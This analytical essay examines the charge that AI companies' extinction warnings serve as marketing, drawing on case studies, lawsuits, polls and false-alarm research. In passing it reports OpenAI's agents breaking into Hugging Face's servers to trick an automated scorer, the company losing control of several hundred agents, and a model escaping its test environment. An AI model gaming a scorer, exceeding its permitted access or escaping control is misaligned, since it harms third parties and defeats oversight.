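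## The charge that AI companies use scares as marketing

Some critics suspect that the public alarm of September 2026 was good for the companies it concerned. OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to go public while current and recently departed employees were saying that the technology might be powerful enough to kill everyone.

Critics make four separate claims about AI companies' warnings. The first three are that the warnings advertise the technology's power to customers and investors, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and that alarm leads to rules that hurt smaller rivals. The fourth and mildest is that the warnings are sincere but still work as promotion. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the first three "clearly false". He has good evidence against a deliberate plot, but it is much weaker against the fourth claim,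 which is the best supported, partly because it asserts so little.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, which he later discussed in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

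Vinsel was mainly complaining about critics. He argued that someone who warns that an app can control people's minds has accepted the company's sales claim that it works, and differs only in calling the effect bad. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he made a related complaint in 2024 that progressive academics kept studying hyped technologies that few people used yet, instead of those already doing harm.

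By 2026 critics were applying the term "criti-hype" to AI companies themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) explains it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This accusation is more serious than Vinsel's charge that academics were credulous, because a company that exaggerates the dangers of its own product may be lying.

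Under both meanings, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the model can do. So researchers can check part of the charge by testing whether the model can do what the warning describes, without knowing anyone's motives.

### Danger as proof of power

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the clearest account of how warnings about a product's danger might help sell it. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies have spent enormous sums on AI, that their business model is still speculative, and that the bet pays off only if people use AI for almost everything. Investors therefore need to believe that they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and in his account nothing makes it sound more powerful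 than the possibility that it could cause extinction.

Others had made the same argument more briefly. In April, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She thought talk of existential risk had gone out of fashion by then, but it returned five months later. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue agents bring companies press coverage and impress potential investors.

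The companies had products and shares to sell. Anthropic was earning money at a rate of $65 billion a year by August, up from $47 billion in May, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time, and In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* puts the banks' fees at $550 million. The warnings did not stop Anthropic from growing, but these figures don't show that they helped, and Kahn attributes part of the growth to demand for its coding tools. A better test would compare companies that warn a lot with similar companies that don't.

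Serazio's inference from dangerous to useful also works better for some dangers than for others. A model that can break into a well-defended network can presumably write good code, so a warning about its hacking is close to a product demonstration. But a model that doesn't stay within its instructions is less attractive to customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to trick an automated scorer, which would give a firm reason to hesitate before letting them handle its invoices. The September warnings were mostly about losing control of AI, so they were poor advertising to customers, though long-term investors may have seen them differently.

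Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. In these commercials, companies seem to prefer promising help with everyday tasks, such as book clubs and fan letters, to suggesting that AI could end the world. He could fairly answer that commercials are for consumers and that danger impresses investors. If so, the evidence should be in what companies tell investors.

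### GPT-2 in 2019

The usual historical example of this charge is OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company announced that the model could continue almost any opening sentence for several paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the work. Headlines reduced this to an AI that was "too dangerous to release".

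OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two recent Brown University graduates had already released their own copy in August, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 overstated the immediate danger, but its account of what the model could do was more accurate. From November anyone could try the model and see that it wrote roughly as described. OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about unicorns, had taken ten attempts, but the company said so at the time. If criti-hype means inflating a technology's power, GPT-2 was a weaker case of it than its reputation suggests. OpenAI had misjudged how people would use the model, and the flood of machine-written text it feared came only with later, better models.

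OpenAI had no customers for GPT-2, but it could still benefit from attention. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. These events are equally consistent with OpenAI using fear as marketing and with OpenAI being worried about its model while also needing money. The people involved provide some evidence that the worry was sincere. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Alexander describes him in those years as so anxious that he constantly insisted OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. He and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later helped to found Anthropic.

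### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic did something similar seven years later, in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It looked at two skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. It found a real jump in exploitation, to a level that the earlier trend would have reached about seven months later, around November. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

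So Anthropic's warning had substance, but it gave the wrong impression to anyone who took it to mean that Mythos was far better at every part of hacking. A seven-month lead is also modest, and justifies little more than giving defenders a head start. Anthropic's conduct roughly matched this, because on 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

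Those two months are hard to interpret. Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding its best model from general sale, but an exclusive, much-discussed product can also build demand. Later events are a little more informative. Kahn notes that in June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. If these models' reputation for hacking contributed to that decision, then advertising their danger lost Anthropic customers.

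The two cases differ most in how easily outsiders could check them. In 2019 two graduates could rebuild the model, while in 2026 Epoch AI had to rely on public evidence about a model that most researchers couldn't use. When a company withholds a model as dangerous, it also keeps it from anyone who might show that it isn't. Outsiders then can't tell caution from concealment unless the company gives access to a few testers whom it can't overrule.

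### Looking past present harms

Marx considers the environmental damage the companies do a greater threat than rogue agents. The linguist Emily Bender, in a BBC quote cited by Tech Policy Lab, also points to the exploitation of workers and describes the companies as saying "look over here". The Zurich experiments found no reliable sign that headlines about extinction make readers less worried about present harms. But a company could try to distract people and fail, so that result doesn't show what the companies intend.

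Kayser-Bril points out that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of an open letter about extinction. As a precedent for deliberate distraction, he argues that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop in 2013, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for high-speed rail in California.

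Policymakers' vocabulary changed, but ChatGPT came out between the second set of documents and the speech, which gave officials a reason independent of anyone's publicity to revise their list of risks. One company's trick with trains is also weak evidence about other companies' AI warnings.

The incident reports of 2026 fit poorly with the claim that companies use scares to distract the public from present harms. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's servers, it drew attention to a present harm that it had just caused. A firm that wanted to distract the public could have talked about curing cancer instead.

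### Rules that hurt smaller rivals

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Alexander considers it the most popular explanation for the warnings. The best-known advocate of this explanation is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups.

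Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

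A large company could frighten the government into passing a law that burdens its smaller competitors far more than itself, and economists take this possibility seriously. Suppose that complying with the law costs every company $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion, but 10 percent for a startup that takes in $50 million.

Amodei (2025) answered for Anthropic in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* by pointing to SB 53, a California law the company supported that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. In the example above, the startup would pay nothing and a company just above the threshold would pay 1 percent of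 its revenue, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks described.

Amodei's other defence is weaker. He wrote that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That gives Anthropic a reason not to harm startups that build products on Claude, but not a reason to spare one that is training a competitor.

SB 53 could still give Anthropic an advantage in two ways. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. Such a law costs almost nothing for a company that already complies, and more for a large rival that has been less careful. The law also exempts small companies, but a successful startup loses that exemption at about the time it becomes a serious competitor. But almost any safety rule with an exemption would have these effects, and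 the rivals large enough for SB 53 to cover can afford the paperwork.

There is also little evidence that one company is responsible for the states' interest in regulation. Amodei noted that the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the ban, but its lobbying can hardly explain such a large margin.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. The investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei defended the company in a post on X. He wrote that whether regulation entrenches large firms "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that license drivers, and predicted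 that models would wait in long queues for approval while China raced ahead. This argument is stronger than the one about startups and SB 53, because an agency that must approve each model before release could slow newcomers much more than a duty to publish documents would, and a well-connected company might get approval sooner.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, accepts that regulation can help big firms but doesn't consider this a strong argument against it. He notes that large restaurant chains can comply with food safety rules more easily than a family business can, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. Training a leading AI model costs vastly more than opening a restaurant, so the AI market has far fewer competitors to lose. Still, his point holds that a law can benefit both the public and large companies, so showing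 that it helps large companies isn't enough to show that it is bad.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

The suspicion also reached court in a different form. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable than they would be under competition.

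According to the plaintiffs, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each expressed agreement the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI.

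The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. Rivals could profit from such an agreement, because each would spend less on development without falling behind the others. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

American antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not be enough. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between companies. Asking publicly for permission makes a conspiracy less likely, though it also shows that he knew about the legal problem. Altman wrote that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to start working to reassure people. The plaintiffs may read this as a promise to coordinate, but it could equally refer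 to safety work that OpenAI would do alone.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, considers the danger real. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. His clients' theory of harm is also hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings were advertising. If customers value fast progress, as the plaintiffs say, a public promise to slow down makes the product less attractive.

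The lawsuit may matter most for the evidence it could uncover. If the companies fail to get it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about why executives issued their warnings and what they expected to gain.

### Testing Alexander's reply

Alexander first answers the charge by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander gives no matching figure for company staff, so "just as" goes beyond his evidence. But the survey makes it very unlikely that companies invented the worry.

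Alexander also compares the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Even so, the scientist with the most to sell warns the least, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts, though the sample is only three people.

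Some of the outsiders are less independent than they look. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which produced people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Warnings from people who trained together and share a funder are weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings. But the grants can't easily explain the views of half the researchers at the main conferences.

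Warnings from people who resigned are harder to dismiss as marketing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Some who reject the warnings still accept that they are sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but valued Coxon's posts for showing what people at the two companies were thinking.

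Alexander then argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they would cooperate instead. He made recognisably the same argument in his September 2026 essay, so he can't have invented it to support a share sale that year.

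Amodei's record shows that he didn't make up his opinion for money, but he may still have a business incentive to publicize it now. The record doesn't show why he published on a particular day, or whether he would have kept quiet if the warnings had been bad for business. Investors may also have helped select AI company leaders with such views, since people who thought AI would be overwhelmingly powerful were the most likely to start companies and the best at raising money for them.

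The argument is also weaker for OpenAI than for Amodei. Fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, as the writer Richard Seymour points out in Jacobin. Its founders held the belief before they had a company, but they also used it to explain why the company should exist.

Alexander quotes a story from The New Yorker that supports both sides. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The story suggests that the proposal wasn't a commercial scheme, since Brockman evidently saw no profit in it, but it also shows a leader of the company judging a safety proposal by its value to the business.

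Finally, he argues that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". People in the industry do complain that the warnings harm it. On the August podcast, Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which has increased opposition to new data centres. Amodei answered that people distrust AI companies mainly because the companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

However, a scare that hurts the AI industry may still help one company. If Anthropic becomes known as the careful laboratory, it may attract worried researchers and cautious corporate customers, while all AI companies share the harm from a hostile public. Planning for this would be selfish but not dumb. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic ever had such a plan, but Alexander's argument doesn't rule it out.

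### Sincere warnings that also sell

Serazio's and Seymour's arguments don't depend on companies deliberately planning scares. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. In his account, belief in the danger becomes a reason to build the technology, because conscientious people must build it before reckless ones do. Someone who thinks this way can sincerely call for both caution and heavy investment in the same speech.

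The claim that warnings work as promotion, whatever the speaker intended, survives most of Alexander's evidence but is close to impossible to refute. A company could avoid the charge only by keeping quiet, and critics would then accuse it, more fairly, of hiding the danger. The claim becomes useful only when someone measures the promotion, for example by checking whether sales or share prices rise after a warning.

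### Evidence that would tell the versions apart

| Version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger advertises power | Sales presentations that cite catastrophe as a sign of quality | Outside tests that confirm the claimed abilities |
| Catastrophe distracts | Internal messages that time a warning to bury another story | Companies publicising harm they have just done |
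| Alarm wins helpful rules | Lobbying for costs that fall on smaller rivals | Lobbying to exempt smaller rivals |
| Sincere warnings still promote | Sales that rise after warnings by people with nothing to gain | Warnings that lose more business than they bring in |

American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company worked on and what it spent, but seldom the wording it asked for, so drafts and letters to legislators are more useful. Lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so a mention of catastrophe there is weak evidence of marketing. The same mention would be stronger evidence if it appeared among the company's strengths in a presentation to investors.

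Costs are good evidence of sincerity when a company can't easily recover them. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was giving up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, though that policy concerns national rivalry as much as safety. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn. The pause must have been expensive for a company in a race, but any firm would stop to fix its security after such an incident, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders believe AI could cause human extinction.

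Outside replication, unlike the other kinds of evidence, doesn't concern motives. Epoch AI could assess what Mythos did without deciding whether Anthropic was honest, frightened or greedy.

### Motive and truth

A laboratory's motive for issuing a warning affects how strong the warning is as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a disinterested laboratory would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. Its warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 8 to 4, or a probability of 67 percent.

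Now suppose that the laboratory gains from alarm, and would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. Its warning is only one and a half times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the probability of danger from 20 percent to 27 percent. The motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but the danger is still no less likely than it was before the laboratory spoke. People who go from "they profit from saying it" to "it is false" are treating the warning as evidence against the danger.

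The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, as Lee notes, and Baker is an investor. If Anthropic's interests make its warnings less informative, Sacks's and Baker's interests also make their reassurances less informative.

Several critics of the industry see the difficulty with this charge. Jones tells readers not to believe the criti-hype, but he calls the existential threat "very real" and worries that AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. He fears that exaggeration will hide those risks. He also writes that the industry's past alarms, including loss of control, have not come to pass, but OpenAI had lost control of several hundred agents less than three months earlier. Blix and Glimmer, who oppose the big technology companies, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that dismissing talk of doom as advertising is "dangerously inadequate"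 for understanding what those companies are doing.

Seymour disputes the truth of the scares as well as the motives behind them. He writes that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that criti-hype depends on confusing a pattern that researchers describe as a goal with a real cause of behaviour. If he is right, a model can't scheme against anyone in the way the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have feared. It could still do serious harm without having goals, just as a badly wired thermostat can start a fire.

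## Who is believed and what false alarms cost

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but they are about twice as likely to think those people believe their own warnings as to think the warnings are marketing. Distrust doesn't seem to stop people from taking the danger seriously, and it probably increases demand for outsiders to check the companies' work. It is less clear whether repeated warnings make people pay less attention, even for tornadoes, where researchers have measured the effect.

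### Speaking against one's own interest

An audience can discount a speaker because it thinks he has a one-sided view of the facts (knowledge bias) or is unwilling to say what he believes (reporting bias). The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated these two reasons in a 1978 experiment. A politician's speech against a polluting company persuaded people more when they thought he had given it to a pro-business audience, because he had nothing to gain by it there. Similarly, in a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for stronger law enforcement, but not when he argued for weaker enforcement.

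Speaking against one's interest removes only the suspicion of reporting bias. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to warn about superintelligence, so it is hard to think he was lying. He could still be wrong, and someone who has spent three years among people who expect superintelligence may well have a one-sided view of it.

When a company that still sells AI warns about its dangers, the effect depends on what the audience thinks the company wants. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes dangerous-sounding AI as an effective message for fundraising but a scary pitch to consumers. People who think the company is addressing customers will take the warning as an admission that could hurt sales, and give it more weight. Those who think it is addressing investors will take it as a boast, and those who suspect it wants rules that hurt its rivals will take it as lobbying.

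A chief executive who warns that his product could kill everyone, and keeps building it, also gives people a reason to believe the warning and think less of him. In August 2026 a CNBC and Generation Lab survey asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about AI leaders. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four didn't trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. The figure was roughly 70 percent for Sam Altman and for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. So years of warning had not earned Amodei more trust than his rivals, at least among the young. (The survey came before his September essay on slowing down.)

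People can accept a claim from someone they wouldn't trust with the technology. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI might wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten of the British public agree. Many of them may have formed that view at work rather than from anything Amodei said.

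### Do people think the warnings are hype?

Politico polled 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, the three days after Amodei's essay. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, The Express Tribune reported. Another 26 percent said such statements are marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, which leaves about a quarter who chose neither.

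The question is about reporting bias, so it measures whether people think the leaders are sincere, not whether they think the leaders are right. The poll also presented the two answers as alternatives, although both can be true, since a sincere warning can still help sell a product.

In the same poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If only about half think the leaders believe their own warnings, then at least 13 percent or so see this risk without thinking the leaders are sincere. Their belief must come from something else, such as the summer's break-ins, independent scientists or films.

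### Whom people would trust instead

A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Just 3 percent had a lot of trust. The scares did not create this distrust. In a 2023 poll listed by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, 82 percent of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Still, Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular became more sceptical of how businesses use it.

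In early October Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 percent, followed by a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33 percent. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. No option reached half, although everyone had three choices. "Independent experts" is also easy to favour because it names no person or institution that could have disappointed anyone.

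An earlier survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, found a similar order among 2,000 adults questioned in the autumn of 2025. For guidance on AI safety they most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies, and one in five trusted nobody. The exception was people who knew little about what AI can already do, who trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits.

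The public rates politicians no better than companies on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, and that most disapprove of President Trump's performance on it.

### Experiments that change the messenger

The most direct test of who people believe should be a preregistered American experiment by Mitts and Raviv, which varied both the message and its source. They measured support for regulation partly with "quasi-behavioral" measures that go beyond stated opinion. The abstract that the Social Science Research Council lists gives the design but no results. The messages concerned racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, so even the full results would not show who people believe about a model that breaks out of its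 test environment.

In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI and the environment, it made almost no difference whether the information came from a scientist or a news article. Neither source had an obvious stake in the answer, so the result might be different for a company's chief executive, who does have one.

Some people who work on AI risk suspect that the public would listen more if fewer of the warnings came from men with technical backgrounds. This is plausible, since people may consider what others like them think before deciding. If it's right, women should be less worried than men, but Navigator found the opposite. Women were far more likely to be anxious than hopeful about AI (45 to 21 percent), while men were evenly split. Women may have other reasons to worry, so this doesn't rule the idea out, and it would be inexpensive to test with an experiment.

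Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest thing to a test of AI executives as messengers. In focus groups, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In late July they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and the researchers report "a sizable persuasive effect" on groups that had earlier treated the danger as conjecture.

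This is the comparison between assertion and documented evidence that the experiments on fear and hope left out. It favours evidence, but the support is weak because the researchers did not assign people at random, the August groups met after more news had come out, and the script had changed in other ways. The new version admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction and dropped an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber. Engagious had also designed the script to lead listeners from their present worries to the need for regulation, so the sessions tested a persuasive pitch rather than a neutral account.

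Participants in the July sessions supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which limits how much the messenger matters for policy. A safety law may therefore lose very little support if executives fail to convince conservatives about extinction.

### Does distrust weaken the warning or strengthen the case for rules?

Distrust of AI companies could make regulation look less necessary or more so. Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate will discount their claims of danger, but he should also discount their claims to have the danger under control.

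In Quinnipiac's September figures, 74 percent distrusted the leaders and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 percent must have been both distrustful and concerned. That is nearly two-thirds of the distrustful. Similarly, at least 60 percent, or four in five of the distrustful, both distrusted the leaders and supported independent safety standards. Distrust therefore doesn't prevent people from believing in the risk or wanting rules. The totals can't show whether it makes either more likely, because people who trust the leaders might support standards even more.

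In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30 percent of adults who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on safety, compared with one in five adults overall. People who wanted human-level AI never built, or built only after proof that it was safe, were also the most likely to trust nobody. This suggests that distrust doesn't mainly lead people to dismiss warnings, because if it did, the very concerned should have been more trusting than average.

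Surveys differ on how trust relates to support for regulation. In the one that Bullock and colleagues analysed, as the Sentience Institute notes, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship in seven countries, so the pattern may be partly American. Trust does matter for people's opinion of AI as a whole. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025), which surveyed 981 American adults, found that trust predicted their views of AI better than media use or knowledge did.

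None of this establishes cause. Disliking AI may lead a person both to distrust the companies that make it and to want rules. Researchers could separate the effect of distrust from that of disliking AI by telling half their participants about a company's broken promise, showing everyone the same warning from that company, and then asking about the risk and a specific law. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess did something similar when they damaged the reputation of an invented news outlet.

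The correlations suggest that distrust raises demand for outside control, but without that experiment I would put little weight on this reading.

People who distrust companies also don't necessarily trust a regulator. In the 2023 poll in which 82 percent of respondents distrusted self-regulation, only 56 percent supported a federal AI agency. Conservatives in the dial tests preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

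### What false alarms do to tornado warnings

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of response to warnings after earlier ones have proved false. Weather researchers can measure it because a tornado warning names a place and a time. They use the false-alarm ratio:

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado / all warnings

In the United States it is about 75 percent.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. This effect is large, and deaths are a better measure than what people say they would do.

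Survey findings are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, although residents' estimates of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's actual ratio and whether people took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. People may learn from false alarms without being able to estimate how common they are, or places with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not adjust for.

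A laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) avoided that second problem. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and some received advice that was wrong more often than others did. More false alarms reduced compliance modestly, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more.

Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that trust in the National Weather Service depended on how accurate people thought it was, and missed tornadoes count as errors just as false alarms do. An AI company could likewise lose trust if it kept quiet about an incident and was then found out.

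### Why AI warnings are different

A tornado warning can be checked by evening, but a warning about a future AI system has no such deadline, so it isn't shown to be false when nothing has happened yet. Evan Hubinger, for example, has estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If the chance is exactly 10 percent, spread evenly over the years, the chance of getting through the first year is about 99 percent. Someone who starts out evenly divided between that estimate and no risk at all should still give the estimate a 49.7 percent chance of being right after one year without the catastrophe, and 47 percent after ten.

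People may not reason like this. If they hear the same warning every year and nothing happens, they may count each year as a false alarm, and the cry-wolf effect depends on what people count as one. No study has measured whether they do this with AI. Concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, which could be because people counted false alarms or because they forgot the warnings.

A warning about AI can also lead companies or governments to prevent the predicted harm, and the warning would then look mistaken. Tornado warnings don't have this problem, because they have no effect on the tornado.

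Narrower predictions are easier to prove wrong. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would soon misuse GPT-2, but nine months later it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is about as close to a false alarm as AI has come. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs can be checked in 2030. If it is wrong, people could also trust him less on extinction, even though the two claims have little to do with each other.

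Critics can fairly complain that someone who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction never has to admit a mistake. The speaker could answer them by adding predictions that others can check within a year or two, such as what the next models can do in a hacking test. Audiences could then judge the speaker's record, as people in tornado country can judge forecasters.

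## How public alarm reaches lawmakers

More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced AI models, although most Americans wanted one. Majorities often wait years for laws they favour. Legislators consider how many people vote on the issue, whether those voters see a difference between the parties, who will spend money to oppose a law, and whether its supporters agree on what it should contain. On AI, all four factors made a law less likely.

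### Where voters rank AI

In October 2026 a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres, which put the subject joint 19th. The economy came first with 22 percent. When Reuters and Ipsos asked for the most important problem facing the country, 3 percent picked AI.

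The share of voters who name AI as their most important issue is a better guide to how many votes a legislator could lose over it than the share who call it a major factor. A voter can call ten issues major factors but name only one as the most important, so exit polls can seem to show more concern about AI than the stricter measure does. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

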